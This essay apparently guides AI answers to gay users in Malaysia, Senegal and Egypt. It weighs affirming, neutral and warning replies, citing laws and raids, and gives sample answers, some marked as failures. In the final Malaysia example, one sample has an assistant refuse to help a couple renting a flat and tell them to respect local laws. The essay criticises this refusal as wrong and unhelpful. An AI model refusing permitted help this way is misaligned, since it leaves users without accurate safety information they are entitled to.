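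Even lawyers seem unsure how far the code applies to consensual sex. *Calls grow for urgent amendment of Section 377* (Sanusi, 2025) reports that police detained 202 men at a spa in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, then failed to prosecute them because "none of them claimed to be victims." A group of lawyers in Kelantan state responded by asking for an amendment to criminalize sodomy even when it is consensual (Kamarudin, 2025, *Lawyers call for Section 377B amendment to criminalise consensual sodomy*). But Queer Lapis, a Malaysian LGBTQ group, warns that prosecutors can already use these sections against anyone who has consensual sex. An assistant shouldn't treat the failed prosecution as proof that consent makes sex between men legal.

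Muslims are also subject to Islamic criminal laws, which differ from place to place. In *Iki Putra Mubarrak v. Kerajaan Negeri Selangor & Anor* (2021), the Federal Court struck down Selangor's ban on "unnatural sex" because a state has no power to make such a law. It later struck down a similar ban in Kelantan. Kuala Lumpur is a federal territory surrounded by Selangor, and its Islamic offenses come from a federal act, so the court's reasoning about state powers probably doesn't help there. A Muslim couple could face a different law after moving a few miles across the city boundary.

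Malaysia's *Syariah Criminal Offences (Federal Territories) Act 1997* punishes sex between men and sex between women with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 ringgit (about US$1,250) and six strokes of whipping. It also bans *khalwat*, which is being alone in suspicious circumstances with someone of the opposite sex who is neither a spouse nor a close relative. When a Muslim user in Kuala Lumpur asks about living with "my boyfriend," the *khalwat* offense applies if the user is a woman but not if the user is a man.

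Recent enforcement has mostly taken place at venues. Police arrested 51 men at a hotel party in May 2026 and are investigating the case as a drug offense, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian police arrest 51 men, seize drugs in raids*. Immigration officers raided a club in September, according to The Star's *Same-sex nightclub raided in KL, four foreigners nabbed* (2026). But private homes aren't always safe. The Selangor ruling arose from a 2018 raid on one, in which religious officers arrested 11 men, according to Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia's Highest Court Strikes Down State Gay Sex Ban* (2021).

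The total number of arrests is uncertain. CNA reports that the campaign group Justice for Sisters counted at least 307 LGBTQ-linked arrests in 2025, while a minister gave a figure of 135 for all of 2022 to 2025. Transgender people face additional charges. *Kelantan changes trans person's charge* (Ghazali, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kelantan changed a charge against a trans person from changing gender to posing as a woman, and that a lawyer questioned its legal basis.

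### Telling a brother in Senegal

Suppose a man in Dakar writes that his older brother keeps asking why he isn't married. He wants to know whether to tell him that he is gay. Supporters of affirmation, neutrality and warning could all agree on this much:

> You don't have to decide now, and you can't take it back once he knows. Police in Senegal have arrested people after tip-offs, and the law now punishes "supporting" gay people, so he could be at risk too. Has he kept a serious secret for you before? Do you depend on him for money or a place to live?

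An affirming answer would begin, "There is nothing wrong with you, and keeping this private isn't a betrayal." A neutral answer would start with the facts and leave the moral question to the user. A warning answer would add, "Unless you're sure of him and have somewhere else to go, I'd wait."

They disagree most about the sentence "There is nothing wrong with you." They disagree less about advising the man to wait, because anyone who learned that he lived in his brother's house would probably do the same. Supporters of neutrality can fairly point out that he asked about his brother, not about himself. But leaving the sentence out would be harder to defend if he had written that he was ashamed.

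Here is a neutral answer that fails:

> Views on homosexuality differ between cultures. Some people find relief in being open, while others prefer to respect their family's traditions. Only you can decide what is right for you.

It balances opinions on a question he didn't ask, and it doesn't mention the arrests. It isn't even neutral, because it implies that telling his brother would be disrespectful.

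### Meeting someone from an app in Egypt

A man in Alexandria has been chatting with someone on Grindr for a week and asks whether it is safe to meet him. The shared part of the answer might be:

> I can't tell you that it's safe. Police and blackmailers in Egypt use fake profiles to arrange meetings. Your messages can be used against you even if you never meet. I'd check whether someone you trust knows him before sending a photo, your number or your address.

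An affirming answer would add that wanting to meet someone is nothing to be ashamed of, while a neutral one would leave that out and let him weigh the risk. A warning meant to deter him would end with "I'd advise you not to go," but one meant to help him would offer to plan a safer meeting.

They disagree about whether to include "I'd advise you not to go," and supporters of warning are also divided. The case for including it is strong if nobody can vouch for the contact, since the man could go to prison for years over one evening. It is weaker if a close friend has known the contact for years.

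An affirming answer could fail like this:

> That's exciting! You deserve connection and joy. I'd suggest picking a place where you both feel comfortable, trusting your instincts, and bringing condoms.

Most of this ordinary dating advice would be harmless in Amsterdam, but it is riskier in Alexandria. The place where he feels most comfortable may be his own flat, and if his date is a policeman, the police would then have his address. His instincts won't help much against an officer whose job is to pose as a date. Outright International reports that police treat condoms as evidence of debauchery. The assistant shouldn't tell him to go without them, but it can warn him about carrying them through the street and suggest that whoever is hosting keep some at home.

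### Sharing a flat in Malaysia

A man in Kuala Lumpur asks whether he and his boyfriend can rent a flat together. All three answers could include this:

> As far as I can tell, no law there stops two men from renting a flat together. Sex between men is a federal crime, and if either of you is Muslim, Islamic law punishes it too. Recent raids have mostly hit clubs, hotels and spas, but officers have also raided a home. A second bedroom would make it easier to pass as flatmates.

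The condition about religion means he doesn't have to type that he is a gay Muslim. Unlike a neutral answer, an affirming one would add that a home together is a good thing to want. A warning answer would state the maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and whipping.

They disagree about that last sentence. Supporters of affirmation may think it would frighten the couple out of a fairly safe plan. The Star's *The reality of Malaysia's laws on homosexuality* (2018) said that prosecutors had not used the law against gay couples. But that article is eight years old, and most people would want to know about a possible 20-year sentence before signing a lease. An answer that left out so basic a fact would hardly be neutral. It is probably best to give the penalty and the enforcement record together: "The maximum is 20 years, but police released the men they detained at a spa in 2025 without charge."

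A warning answer that fails might read:

> Homosexuality is illegal in Malaysia and punishable by 20 years in prison. I can't help you live with a same-sex partner. Please respect local laws.

This answer gets the law wrong, because the penal code punishes particular sexual acts, not being gay or sharing a flat. It also presents the maximum sentence as the usual one and omits Islamic law, which may matter more if either man is Muslim. Its last line is an instruction to obey, which is a moral judgment and does nothing to protect the couple. They may well rent the one-bedroom flat anyway, without agreeing on what to tell the landlord.
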